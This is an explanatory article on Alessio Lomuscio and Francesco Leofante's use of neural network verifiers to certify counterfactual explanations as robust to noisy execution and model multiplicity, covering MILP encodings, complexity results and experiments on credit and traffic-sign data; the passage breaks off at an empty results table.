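# Alessio Lomuscio on Robust Counterfactual Explanations by Formal Verification

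## Counterfactual explanations, neural network verification and who wrote what

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have reversed a model's decision about them. Leofante (2023) gives a made-up example in *Robust Explainable AI*. A 30-year-old asks a bank for £15,000 over 24 months, and the bank's neural network rejects the application. The bank explains that a request for £10,000 would have succeeded. The applicant then asks for £9,900, and the network rejects that too.

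Francesco Leofante is a researcher at Imperial College London, where Alessio Lomuscio is Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence. Lomuscio works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. In two 2023 papers, he and Leofante used programs that verify neural networks to prove that advice still works when a person follows it slightly inexactly. In the loan case, such a proof would guarantee that the network accepts any amount within a certain margin of the £10,000, perhaps £200 either way.

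It helps to keep the explanation apart from the advice. The counterfactual explanation is the altered application itself: age 30, £10,000, 24 months. Recourse is the advice that someone draws from it, here "ask for less". An altered application with the age set to 25 might also turn the refusal into an acceptance, and it would be a perfectly good counterfactual, but nobody can act on it. A semifactual explanation is a changed input for which the decision stays the same: "even if you had asked for £14,000, we would have refused". Leofante and Lomuscio (2023), in *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems*, use "contrastive explanation" as a joint name for counterfactuals and semifactuals. (They shorten it to CE, which in several of Leofante's other papers means counterfactual explanation only.)

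Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Write $x_F$ for the original input, $\mathcal{M}$ for a model with two possible decisions, 0 and 1, and $c$ for the decision it gave to $x_F$. With $d$ as some measure of distance between inputs, the problem is

$$\arg\min_x \; d(x_F, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{M}(x) = 1 - c.$$

The problem is to find which of the inputs that get the other decision is nearest to the original. Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes to the separate features. It favours answers that alter only a few features, and researchers often treat it as a rough proxy for the effort the person will have to make. Most methods follow Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell and solve a modified problem. They minimise $\ell(\mathcal{M}(x), 1-c) + \lambda \cdot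 d(x_F, x)$, where $\ell$ is a differentiable penalty for being far from the desired decision and $\lambda$ sets the weight of distance against that penalty. A program can then follow the slope of the penalty towards an answer, though it may stop at one that is not the nearest.

Either way, the objective rewards closeness, so the nearest counterfactual always lies at the decision boundary, the surface where the network's decision flips. A counterfactual with room on every side inside the accepted region can't be the nearest, because the network would still accept it if it were moved slightly towards the original application. At the boundary, however, a tiny change to the counterfactual can lead to a refusal.

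This does not quite account for the £9,900. If the network accepted every amount up to £10,000 and refused everything above, it would refuse £10,100 but accept £9,900. Leofante's example works only if the network accepts a narrow range around £10,000 and refuses amounts on either side. No bank would write such a rule, but ordinary training does not prevent a network from learning one. Leofante, citing an analysis by Pawelczyk and colleagues, says that counterfactuals are often indistinguishable from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

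Leofante and Lomuscio go further and argue that if the decision on a counterfactual changes radically after a slight modification, the counterfactual is probably an artefact of the network and does not explain how it classifies. That seems right for the narrow strip, but it does not hold for the plain cut-off, where the nearest counterfactual is just as fragile yet describes the bank's rule exactly. In both cases the applicant still has the practical complaint that they did more or less what the bank advised and got nothing for it.

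### Four ways for the advice to fail

The applicant's case is an example of noisy execution, in which a person follows the advice only approximately. The new input differs slightly from the recommended one, while the network stays the same. Leofante and Lomuscio cite studies reporting that people rarely carry out recommendations exactly. They bound the difference by a noise radius, δ, the largest change allowed to any single feature of the recommended input.

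In model shift, the network changes while the application stays the same. A bank might advise an applicant to request £10,000, which its network would accept, and then retrain the network on new data before the applicant returns with that request. Leofante says the bank then faces a dilemma, because it must either honour the old advice, which the new data may contradict, or discard it and upset the customer. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that even slight changes to a model's parameters often invalidate counterfactuals from existing methods.

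Model multiplicity can occur without any time passing. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, in *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling*, use the term for the situation in which developers can train several equally good models for one task, and those models may disagree about the same input. Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani give the example of an unemployed 30-year-old with a low credit rating. One model refuses the loan but would grant it if the rating rose to medium. A second, equally accurate model would refuse it at both ratings. The bank might have deployed either model, so it is hard to say in what sense "raise your rating to medium" is the reason for the refusal. The two models may also differ greatly in their internals, even in their architecture, whereas work on model shift usually assumes a bound on how far the parameters move.

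The remaining threat is a change to the original input. In *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, Leofante and Potyka (2024) describe methods for which a minor change in the input causes a major change in the explanation. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a few pounds could then receive quite different advice. Both pieces of advice may work, but the difference is confusing and, as Leofante and Potyka point out, attackers could exploit it.

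A defence against one of these threats does not necessarily protect against another. A proof that today's network accepts every amount between £9,800 and £10,200 does not cover next year's network, or the one the bank trained last spring but never used. Nor does it prevent the applicant's neighbour from getting unrelated advice.

### How verification works

A tester could check the £10,000 by trying nearby applications, such as £9,900, £9,950 and £10,050, each with a slightly different loan period, but there would always be untested ones in between. Lomuscio calls testing in general "inherently limited in coverage" in the summary of a talk for I-X, an AI initiative at Imperial. Verification uses a single proof to cover all of the infinitely many points in a neighbourhood of a chosen input.

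Such a proof is possible because the networks have a simple structure. A feed-forward network passes its input through layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using learned weights, and adds a constant. In a ReLU network, the node then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive result unchanged (the node is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the node is "off"). The last layer produces one score for each decision, and the network outputs the decision with the higher score. For any fixed choice of which nodes are on, the whole network is a linear function.

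The property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same decision for every input within a stated distance of a given point. If the point is the recommended application and the distance is δ, this is the claim that the advice tolerates noise of size δ. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, divide the available methods into complete and incomplete ones. Incomplete methods overestimate the range of outputs that a region of inputs can produce. They are often fast, but because the overestimate includes outputs that never occur, they can fail to confirm that a robust network is robust, and so leave sound advice without a certificate. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns an input that violates it, which here is an application that would fail.

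One way to build a complete verifier is to turn the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The difficulty is the kink in ReLU at zero. The verifier begins by computing, for each node, a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on its incoming sum $z$, given the region of inputs under study. If $l \geq 0$ the node is always on, and if $u \leq 0$ it is always off. Only a node whose bounds lie on both sides of zero needs a switch, a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1. With $y$ for the node's output, the constraints are

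$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq u \cdot b, \qquad y \leq z - l \cdot (1 - b).$$

Setting $b = 1$ turns the last constraint into $y \leq z$, which together with $y \geq z$ forces $y = z$, so the node is on. Setting $b = 0$ gives $y \leq 0$, which together with $y \geq 0$ forces $y = 0$, so the node is off. The remaining constraints ensure that $z$ has the right sign in each case. The encoding is exact, so any solution of the program corresponds to a real run of the network.

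To check the loan advice, the verifier adds constraints that keep the application within δ of the recommended one and make the "refuse" score at least as high as the "accept" score. A solver then searches for a solution, which would be an application close to the recommended one that the network does not accept. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the advice is robust for that δ.

The switches make the problem hard to solve. With $n$ undecided nodes there are $2^n$ patterns of on and off, too many to check one by one in any but a small network. Solvers therefore use branch and bound. They first let each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. They then split the problem into cases and drop a case as soon as its linear program has no solution.

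Botoeva and colleagues, including Lomuscio, sped this up by looking for dependencies between nodes. In their small example, a second-layer node takes the output of one first-layer node, which lies between 0 and 2, and subtracts the output of another. If the node being subtracted is off, the difference also lies between 0 and 2, so the second-layer node must be on, and the solver can skip the case where both are off. Each such dependency rules out a quarter of the patterns. Their program, Venus, ran at least ten times faster than competing tools on the networks they tried. Even so, they wrote in 2020 that no method scaled to the networks then used in industry, such as those in autonomous vehicles.

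Lomuscio's group also built VeriNet, which uses symbolic interval propagation. This method carries bounds through the network as formulas in the input variables, which makes them tighter than plain numerical ranges. Venus and VeriNet both took part in the first competition for neural network verifiers in 2020, which did not rank its entrants. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab reported in *SAIL (formerly VAS) group participates in VNN-COMP* (2020) that both were among the top performers on several benchmarks. Leofante and Lomuscio's work on explanations is new in what they use the verifiers to check; they run Venus and VeriNet as black boxes, and any other complete verifier could replace them.

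### Lomuscio's programme and the 2023 papers

Lomuscio worked in logic before he turned to neural networks. On his Imperial page, *Towards Verifiable AI*, he dates his doctorate in formal epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, to 1999 and lists his research themes since then. In the 2000s he worked on model checking for multi-agent systems, in which a program checks the possible behaviours of several interacting agents against a logical specification. Larger systems and robot swarms followed. Machine learning models appear in the list from 2015, and multimodal and agentic AI, including models that combine vision, language and action, from 2025.

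Lomuscio still pursues his older interests. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify groups of neural agents with memory against formulas of temporal logic, for instance that an agent will always remain in a safe region. One of their two main algorithms is again a MILP.

Lomuscio's stated aim is "verifiable AI", meaning scalable verification methods and formal guarantees for machine learning models, autonomous agents and systems that mix learning with symbolic reasoning. Silverman's Imperial article on explainable AI, *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, quotes him describing a more ambitious aim, proofs "that will give us complete confidence" in safety-critical systems "in all scenarios". The proofs about explanations are far more modest because each covers one network, one recommended input and one radius. Lomuscio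 is also founder and chief technology officer of Safe Intelligence, a company that helps customers build and check robust machine learning systems, so he has a commercial as well as an academic interest in verification.

Lomuscio has said less about explanation. In Silverman's article he calls deep learning systems "huge, deep and inaccessible" and compares them to black boxes, but the remedy he describes is verification. The abstract of a 2021 talk, published by the Tommy Flowers Network in *Data Science* (2021), lists fragility and the difficulty of certification and explainability as obstacles to deploying AI, and includes explainability and fairness among his group's research areas. The home page of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, which he leads, mentions monitoring systems after deployment "with a focus on making them explainable". None of these remarks concerns counterfactual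 explanations, on which his published position is the one he shares with Leofante.

They first presented it at the AAMAS conference in London in May and June 2023, in the three-page extended abstract that the definitions above come from. The full version, Leofante and Lomuscio (2023), *Robust explanations for human-neural multi-agent systems with formal verification*, followed at EUMAS in Naples that September. Both papers deal with noisy execution. The "human-neural multi-agent system" in the titles is their term for people and neural-network agents that interact towards common goals, and it connects the work to Lomuscio's earlier research on agents. The term is slightly odd for a bank and a rejected applicant, whose goals overlap only in part, but the method does not depend on it.

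Leofante wrote the paper on model multiplicity with Elena Botoeva and Vineet Rajani, both at the University of Kent, for the KR conference of September 2023. Lomuscio is not an author, but he is indirectly connected to it. The paper cites the AAMAS abstract, and it extends its argument to models with different architectures by following a MILP construction that Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio published in 2020. Botoeva had also worked with Lomuscio on Venus while at Imperial.

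Yet another group, Junqi Jiang, Leofante, Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni, all at Imperial, worked on model shift. Leofante is the common member of these groups. In August 2022 he began a four-year project to extend network verification to explanations. He lists twelve publications on the project's page, *ConTrust*, and Lomuscio co-authored two of them, the AAMAS abstract and its EUMAS version.

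## What is proved about noise and about several models

### Robustness to noisy execution

Let $f$ be a network with two decisions, 0 for "refuse" and 1 for "accept", and suppose that it refuses the original application $x_F$. Leofante and Lomuscio call a counterfactual $x$ robust to noisy execution up to δ if

$$f(x') = 1 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \delta.$$

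The norm $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any single feature, so the condition covers a box centred on the recommended application. For a semifactual the condition is $f(x') = 0$. In both cases every input in the box must get the same decision as $x$.

This is local robustness at $x$, so once $x$ is fixed, the condition doesn't depend on the original application $x_F$. But $x_F$ does limit how large δ can be, because the network rejects $x_F$ and so the box can't contain it. For example, advice to ask for £10,000 instead of £15,000 can't be robust to an error of £5,000.

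A box is convenient for the applicant because, as Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, it gives each feature its own interval, as in "a salary anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200", and the person can move within each interval independently. But a single δ for all features makes sense only if they share a scale. If the network rescales loan amounts of up to £50,000 and periods of up to 60 months to run from 0 to 1, then δ = 0.004 allows £200 either way on the amount and about a week on the period. The box will also contain some applications that nobody would submit, and refusal of any one of them prevents certification.

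### Why finding and certifying are both hard

Leofante and Lomuscio divide the work into two yes-or-no questions. They show that deciding whether a counterfactual exists for a given input is NP-complete, and that deciding whether a particular counterfactual is robust up to δ is coNP-complete.

NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently, as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) explain in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. A counterfactual within the distance limit $D$ proves that one exists, and anyone can check it by running the network once and measuring the distance. coNP is the class of questions for which a "no" has such a proof. A nearby application that the network refuses proves that the advice is not robust. Nobody knows how to give equally short proofs, for all networks, that no counterfactual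 exists or that every neighbour gets accepted. "Complete" means the question is also at least as hard as any other in its class, so a polynomial-time method for either question would show that P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

A counterfactual $x$ fails to be robust up to δ exactly when $x$ has a counterfactual of its own within δ, so the same complete verifier can both find counterfactuals and certify their robustness. To find a counterfactual, the program uses the verifier to check whether the network refuses every input within $D$ of $x_F$. If it does not, the verifier returns an input that the network accepts, and this input is the counterfactual. To certify that $x$ is robust, the program runs the local robustness check at $x$, and a successful proof is the certificate.

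The hardness comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a construction that turns any such formula into a ReLU network whose score is 0 when every input is ½. With inputs between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is some number $n$ if the formula has a solution and at most $n - 1$ if it has none. If a bank accepts scores above $n - ½$ and an applicant's features all equal ½, then a counterfactual that changes no feature by more than ½ exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A quick way to find counterfactuals would therefore be a quick way to solve 3-SAT.

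Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks on which much of this literature relies. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the proof. The original argument for membership in NP relied on guessing a suitable input, but did not show that the input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which nodes are on. Fixing that pattern leaves only a linear program, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of manageable length. They also repaired the reduction from 3-SAT, so the result stands.

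Verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). Approximating the nearest counterfactual is also hard. Artelt and colleagues cite a result by Weng and others that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a distance within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ of the minimum, where $n$ is now the number of neurons. For yes-or-no features and the penalised objective of Wachter and colleagues, Artelt and colleagues prove that even an exponentially large factor cannot be guaranteed. They recommend aiming for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one.

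All of this concerns worst cases. In practice, certifying tends to be easier than finding, because a small box leaves few nodes undecided. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed this for local robustness in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, but the time needed is still hard to predict. They tested a related property on a 300-node aircraft collision-avoidance network, checking whether any score moved by more than a set amount within equal-sized boxes around five points. Without parallel computing, the checks took from five seconds to more than ten hours.

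### Measuring the noise radius

If another method has already produced a counterfactual and the user has chosen a δ, one verification query is enough to check whether the counterfactual is robust. Leofante and Lomuscio's second algorithm looks for a counterfactual itself and, if one exists, runs a binary search for the largest δ at which the verifier can prove robustness. Binary search is valid here because robustness at one δ implies robustness at every smaller δ. Katz and colleagues had already suggested such a search for ordinary inputs, and remarked that a tiny δ may be acceptable for a point near the boundary between two labels. A counterfactual needs a larger δ because a person has to reach it.

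Two invented linear models with two features, $a$ and $b$, will serve as an illustration. Model A accepts if $2a + b - 3$ is positive. The applicant is at (0.5, 1), where the expression equals −1, and so A refuses. Suppose the first step finds the counterfactual (1.1, 1), where the expression equals 0.2. The search might then start with the range from 0 to 0.4:

- At δ = 0.2 the proof fails, because A refuses (0.9, 0.8).
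- At δ = 0.1 it fails again, because A refuses (1.0, 0.9).
- At δ = 0.05 the verifier finds a proof.
- At δ = 0.075 the proof fails.
- At δ = 0.0625 it succeeds.

The true limit lies between 0.0625 and 0.075, and each further query halves the gap. In this simple case we can also compute the limit directly. The worst noise lowers both features by δ, which reduces the margin of 0.2 by $3\delta$, so the point tolerates any δ below 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The program should report the largest δ it has proved. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the reported radius may be too small, but it is still safe.

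The proof depends on access to the network's weights. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) shows that, without knowing how a model behaves between inputs, one would have to check every neighbour, so black-box methods can only approximate this check.

The binary search measures the radius of whichever point the first step found and does not look for the point with the largest radius. At (1.4, 1), A's expression equals 0.8 and the tolerable noise is just under 0.267, four times as much, for a change of 0.9 instead of 0.6. An applicant might well accept a 50% larger change for that margin, but the algorithm would not look for that point. Leofante and Lomuscio suggest that users and regulators keep only explanations whose radius δ is large enough.

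Maragno and colleagues instead fix the radius first, then look for the nearest point whose whole box lies in the accepted region. Their method alternates between two optimisation problems, one to find a candidate point and the other to find the noise most harmful to it. For model A, with a required radius of 0.2 and Manhattan distance, the first candidate is the nearest counterfactual, at about (1, 1). The most harmful noise lowers both features by 0.2, which leads to a refusal. The method then requires the next candidate to be accepted under this noise, which moves it to about (1.3, 1). No noise within the radius now leads to a refusal, so the search stops.

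On a real network the exchange may take many rounds, but Maragno and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks it ends after finitely many, with every score in the box no more than a chosen tolerance below the acceptance threshold. Raising the threshold by that tolerance beforehand would remove the shortfall. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) applies the same procedure to another type of classifier. The procedure has to answer a harder question, which is whether there is a point whose neighbours are all accepted. This combines a search with a proof, and questions of this form belong to a class, $\Sigma_2^p$, that many researchers believe to be larger than NP. Leofante and Lomuscio keep the search and the proof separate, so a standard verifier can handle each of their queries.

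### Adding a second model

Suppose the bank also trained model B, which accepts if $a + 2b - 3.2$ is positive. B refuses the applicant too, with a value of −0.7. At (1.1, 1) its value is −0.1, so B refuses the application that A accepts with a proven margin for noise. At (1.4, 1) its value is 0.2, so B accepts.

Maragno and colleagues show that, in general, no margin under A is large enough to guarantee acceptance by B. Take a model that accepts whenever the second feature is at least 1, and a counterfactual at height 1 + δ, which tolerates noise of δ. If the boundary is tilted so that it rises by a small amount η for each unit of the first feature, a counterfactual whose first feature exceeds δ/η is rejected, however large δ is and however small the tilt. (The coordinates they print put the point only half that far out, where it is still accepted, but moving it further out repairs the example.)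 The argument depends on the first feature having a wide enough range. If that feature can't exceed 1, a tilt smaller than δ doesn't invalidate the counterfactual. A noise margin may therefore give some protection against small changes to a model, but it gives none against an arbitrary second model such as B.

Leofante and colleagues, in the KR paper on model multiplicity, therefore define robustness for a set of models directly. Take models $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_n$ that all give the original input $x_F$ the same decision $c$. A point $x$ is a robust counterfactual across the set if it lies within $D$ of $x_F$ and

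$$\mathcal{M}_j(x) = 1 - c \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, n.$$

The models have to agree on $x_F$ because otherwise there is no single decision to reverse. If A rejected the applicant and B accepted, a counterfactual for both would have to be accepted by A and rejected by B. The requirement therefore excludes applicants on whom the models disagree, and those cases need a different treatment.

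This kind of robustness is a relational property, meaning that it concerns several runs together, so no single model's output can show whether it holds. Researchers in program verification had already met such properties, for instance when comparing two versions of a program. One of their solutions was to merge the programs into a single product program and verify that. Katz and colleagues had used a similar method for neural networks, with two copies of one network receiving different inputs. Leofante and colleagues instead merge different networks that receive the same input.

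### The product network

The construction assumes feed-forward ReLU networks with the same number and sizes of layers. The first layer of the product stacks the first layers of all the models, so every model receives the same input $x$. In the later layers, the weights between different models are zero, so each model computes what it would have computed alone. These layers produce two scores for each model $j$, $o_c^j$ for the original decision and $o_{1-c}^j$ for the opposite one.

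Three more layers compare the scores. The first of them computes two quantities for each model,

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(o_c^j - o_{1-c}^j), \qquad \bar{z}_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(o_{1-c}^j - o_c^j).$$

If model $j$ still favours the original decision, $z_j$ is positive and $\bar{z}_j$ is zero. If it favours the opposite decision, the values are the other way round, and in a tie both are zero. The next layer computes $y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z_j)$, which equals 1 when $z_j = 0$ and is smaller otherwise, together with the sum $z_j + \bar{z}_j$. The last layer outputs

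$$v = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j, \qquad u_j = z_j + \bar{z}_j.$$

No $y_j$ can exceed 1, so their average is 1 only if every $y_j$ is 1. Hence $v = 0$ exactly when no model scores the original decision higher than the alternative. This still allows ties. The outputs $u_j$ detect them, because $u_j$ is the absolute difference between the two scores of model $j$ and is zero only when they are equal. So if $v = 0$ and every $u_j$ is positive, all the models have flipped.

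Ties may look like a technicality, but standard deep learning software usually resolves them in favour of the decision with the lower number. With 0 for "refuse", a tied applicant would get a refusal. The two linear models show the outputs at work, if one gives each a "refuse" score of 0 and an "accept" score equal to its expression:

| Point $(a, b)$ | A's expression | B's expression | $v$ | $u_A$ | $u_B$ | Outcome |
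|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | B still refuses |
| (1.2, 1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | B is tied |
| (1.4, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | both accept |

Leofante and colleagues use the construction to prove that deciding whether a robust counterfactual exists across a set of networks with the same architecture is NP-complete. The problem is at least as hard as the one for a single network, because a set may have only one member, and they rely on *Reluplex* for the hardness of the single-network problem. To show that the problem is in NP, they use the product to turn it into a question about the outputs of one network, whose size grows in proportion to the number of models. This half of the theorem also follows more simply from the fact that a proposed counterfactual can be checked by running it through every model. The product network is mainly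 useful in practice, because it lets a verifier written for one network search for a point that satisfies all of them.

Their second theorem drops the condition on architecture: the existence question is again NP-complete for any set of models that compute piecewise-linear functions, even if the models differ in depth or width. Because the layers of different networks may not line up, Leofante and colleagues build the product as a MILP. Sälzer and Lange note that such an encoding needs a bound on each node's incoming sum, which is available only if the inputs are bounded. Here the distance limit $D$ bounds the inputs.

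They also use the MILP to compute counterfactuals. It contains one copy of the usual encoding for each model, with separate on/off switches but a shared input $x$, and it finds the point closest to $x_F$ in Manhattan distance at which every model flips. For A and B this point is just beyond (0.933, 1.133), a total change of about 0.567. That is a smaller change than the one to (1.1, 1), which worked only for A, because raising $b$ a little is an efficient way to flip B.

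*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the method as a baseline under the name Product-MIP. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) objects that the method requires access to the models' internals and handles only networks of the same architecture. The objection about access is correct. The objection about architecture applies to the product network but not to the second theorem, whose MILP can combine different architectures.

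### Noise and several models together

The closest common point for A and B lies at the corner where their two boundaries cross. It satisfies both models and tolerates almost no noise in either. The opposite failure occurred at (1.1, 1), with proven tolerance under A and a refusal from B. An applicant who wants protection against both threats needs every listed model to accept every input in the box:

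$$\mathcal{M}_j(x') = 1 - c \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \delta.$$

Checking this requires no new method. The condition holds for all the models if and only if it holds for each one separately, and for a single model it is a local robustness query at $x$. A bank with five candidate models can run five queries, in parallel if needed. If one fails, the verifier returns the application that violates the condition, and the bank also knows which model rejected it. The product of the models is useful for finding a common $x$, but it isn't needed to check a given $x$.

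The joint noise radius is therefore the smallest of the individual radii. At (1.4, 1), model A tolerates noise of just under 0.267 and model B just under 0.067, so the certificate for the pair covers noise only up to 0.067. It applies only to the two listed models. An applicant who misses the target by 0.1 has no guarantee, although both models may still accept.

Finding the nearest point with a required joint radius is harder, for the same reason as with one model, but in the linear illustration it can be done by hand. For a radius just under 0.1, both expressions must equal at least 0.3, and the nearest such point is about (1.033, 1.233). The total change is 0.767, less than the 0.9 needed to reach (1.4, 1), yet the joint radius rises from 0.067 to 0.1. Model A's margin shrinks from 0.267 to 0.1, but B's margin was limiting the certificate.

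## What the experiments on trained networks found

### Noise around credit advice

Leofante and Lomuscio ran three of their four experiments on HELOC, a dataset of anonymised applications from real homeowners for a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on the borrower's house. Their classifier was a neural network that scores such applications, and they used Venus and VeriNet to produce the proofs. The AAMAS abstract describes the results in words, without radii or network sizes.

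The first experiment tested explanations from the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) of Dhurandhar and colleagues, a popular program that uses gradients to find counterfactuals and semifactuals. Leofante and Lomuscio ran a local robustness query on these explanations for different values of δ. Both kinds were robust for small δ, but most explanations failed at larger values.

Every counterfactual fails at some δ, because the box eventually grows to reach the original application. The result therefore matters only if people really make errors as large as the larger values of δ. Leofante and Lomuscio object that, without an audit, CEM's users can't tell how much error an explanation tolerates. They don't fault CEM for the failures themselves, since it wasn't designed for robustness.

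In the second experiment, the program generated its own counterfactuals and measured the radius of each by binary search. The radii were small on average, roughly as expected, since the program does not look for points with a large radius. Proof alone does not make advice more robust, but it gives the applicant a measure of how fragile the advice is, which CEM does not. If a regulator discards every explanation with a small radius, as Leofante and Lomuscio suggest, some applicants will be left with no advice unless the program goes on to look for another point.

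A small radius can fail to protect against any error in a whole-number feature. HELOC has many such features, including the number of accounts a person holds and the number of months since a missed payment. Suppose the network rescales a count of up to 100 accounts to run from 0 to 1. One account more or less is then a change of 0.01, so a certificate with δ = 0.005 is correct but does not cover any application with a different number of accounts.

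The third experiment added actionability. Leofante and Lomuscio divided the features in advance into those a person can change, such as education level, and those they can't, such as ethnicity. The program then searched for counterfactuals that alter only the first group. This fits easily into verification, because a feature that must not change gets an interval of zero width. Leofante and Lomuscio say the resulting advice is achievable in practice and guaranteed to work for any error below the proved radius.

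The guarantee follows from the proof, but whether an applicant can act on the advice depends on which features are listed as changeable. Labelling each feature as either changeable or fixed is crude, because education can go up but not down, and a borrower can't add ten years to the age of their oldest account by next month. One-sided limits would be just as easy to give to a verifier, but someone would still have to set them for each feature, and perhaps for each applicant.

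### Traffic signs

The fourth experiment used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of photographs of road signs in very different light and weather. Leofante and Lomuscio trained a convolutional network on it, which applies the same small filters across an image. They wanted to know whether the network would still recognise a sign after changes in contrast and brightness.

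The usual formula for changing a photograph's contrast and brightness replaces each pixel value $p$ with $\alpha p + \beta$, where α controls contrast and β controls brightness. For any one photograph, the new image depends linearly on these two numbers alone, even though thousands of pixels change. A verifier can therefore treat the formula as an extra first layer of the network and search a range of values for α and β for a pair that changes the network's answer.

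If the verifier proves that no such pair exists, every pair in the rectangle yields a semifactual, for instance "even if the picture were this much darker, the network would still see a stop sign". Leofante and Lomuscio built an interface with two sliders that let a user move through the rectangle and look at the images. If the proof fails, the program shows an example of conditions under which the network goes wrong.

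The brightness guarantee differs from the one for credit advice because all the pixels must change together, whereas in a noise box each feature can change independently. A network could pass the brightness test and still misread a sign after tiny, unrelated changes to individual pixels. The proof also covers only one photograph at a time, and it shows that the network's answer stays the same, not that the answer is right. No one needs recourse here, since no one is trying to turn a stop sign into something else. The proof would mainly be useful to an engineer or a regulator who wants to know when to distrust the network.

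### The nearest mistake and the worst one

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), criticise the method on this same benchmark. In their example, a network correctly recognises a stop sign. The nearest decision boundary leads to "no passing", a fairly harmless mistake, whereas reading the sign as "60 kph" would be dangerous. They object that Leofante and Lomuscio's analysis moves towards the nearest boundary regardless of how dangerous the resulting mistake would be, and that it returns whole modified images without showing which features matter.

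To illustrate the first objection with invented numbers, suppose that changes of 0.02 can make the network classify a stop sign as "no passing", but that it takes changes of 0.08 to make it answer "60 kph". A proof that the answer stays "stop" can't extend beyond 0.02. The proof also rules out "60 kph" up to that radius, so it errs on the side of safety, but it greatly understates the network's resistance to the mistake that could kill someone. A simple remedy is to use the same verifiers to check only whether the score for "60 kph" ever reaches the score for "stop". The objection doesn't apply to a loan, since there is only one other decision.

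The complaint about features also depends on the data. A counterfactual loan application shows what changed, such as the amount dropping from £15,000 to £10,000, but a darker photograph doesn't show which part of the sign the network relies on.

Wang and colleagues' own method, ViTaX, first ranks the pixel values by how strongly each affects the score of the dangerous class. To build the explanation, a binary search then looks for the longest list of top-ranked values that can all change by up to a set amount while a solver still proves that "stop" scores higher than "60 kph". The guarantee is narrower than the one it is meant to improve on. It covers only one target class, so the network could still classify the sign as "no passing", and it assumes that everything off the list stays fixed.

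On GTSRB the lists contained about 31 values on average. Wang and colleagues consider short lists better because they are easier to understand. But the search looks for the longest list it can prove, so a short list also means that the proof failed early.

The ViTaX paper offers thin evidence against Leofante and Lomuscio's method. It lists the method among those that ViTaX significantly outperforms, but compares the two only in a single figure about one stop sign, without scores. The method is left out of the table because the paper's measures apply to sets of features, and Leofante and Lomuscio's program returns whole inputs. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the claim that ViTaX outperforms the method without support.

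Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX, an earlier method that uses verification to find features sufficient for a decision against every alternative. On GTSRB, ViTaX took an average of 47 seconds per explanation and VeriX took 1,536. Part of the time saving comes from the binary search, which needs few calls to the solver. On "robustness against noisy execution", ViTaX scored 0.70 and VeriX 0.93. Despite its name, this score comes from a sampling test. Wang and colleagues replaced features outside the list with features from images of the target class, 500 times, and counted how often the network avoided switching to that class.

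### Five networks, then fifty

The experiments described so far each concern a single network. In the KR paper, Leofante and colleagues tested what happens to advice when the bank might equally well have deployed a different network. They trained networks with the same architecture on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, changing only the random seed from which training starts. The networks had practically the same accuracy. For each network, they generated 50 counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues and 50 with a method by Van Looveren and Klaise, which steers the search towards typical examples of the desired class. They then tested every counterfactual on the other networks.

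The paper gives percentages. With 50 counterfactuals per network, they convert to these counts:

| Networks in the set | Counterfactuals per method | Valid on all: Wachter and colleagues | Valid on all: Van Looveren and Klaise |
|---|---|---|---|
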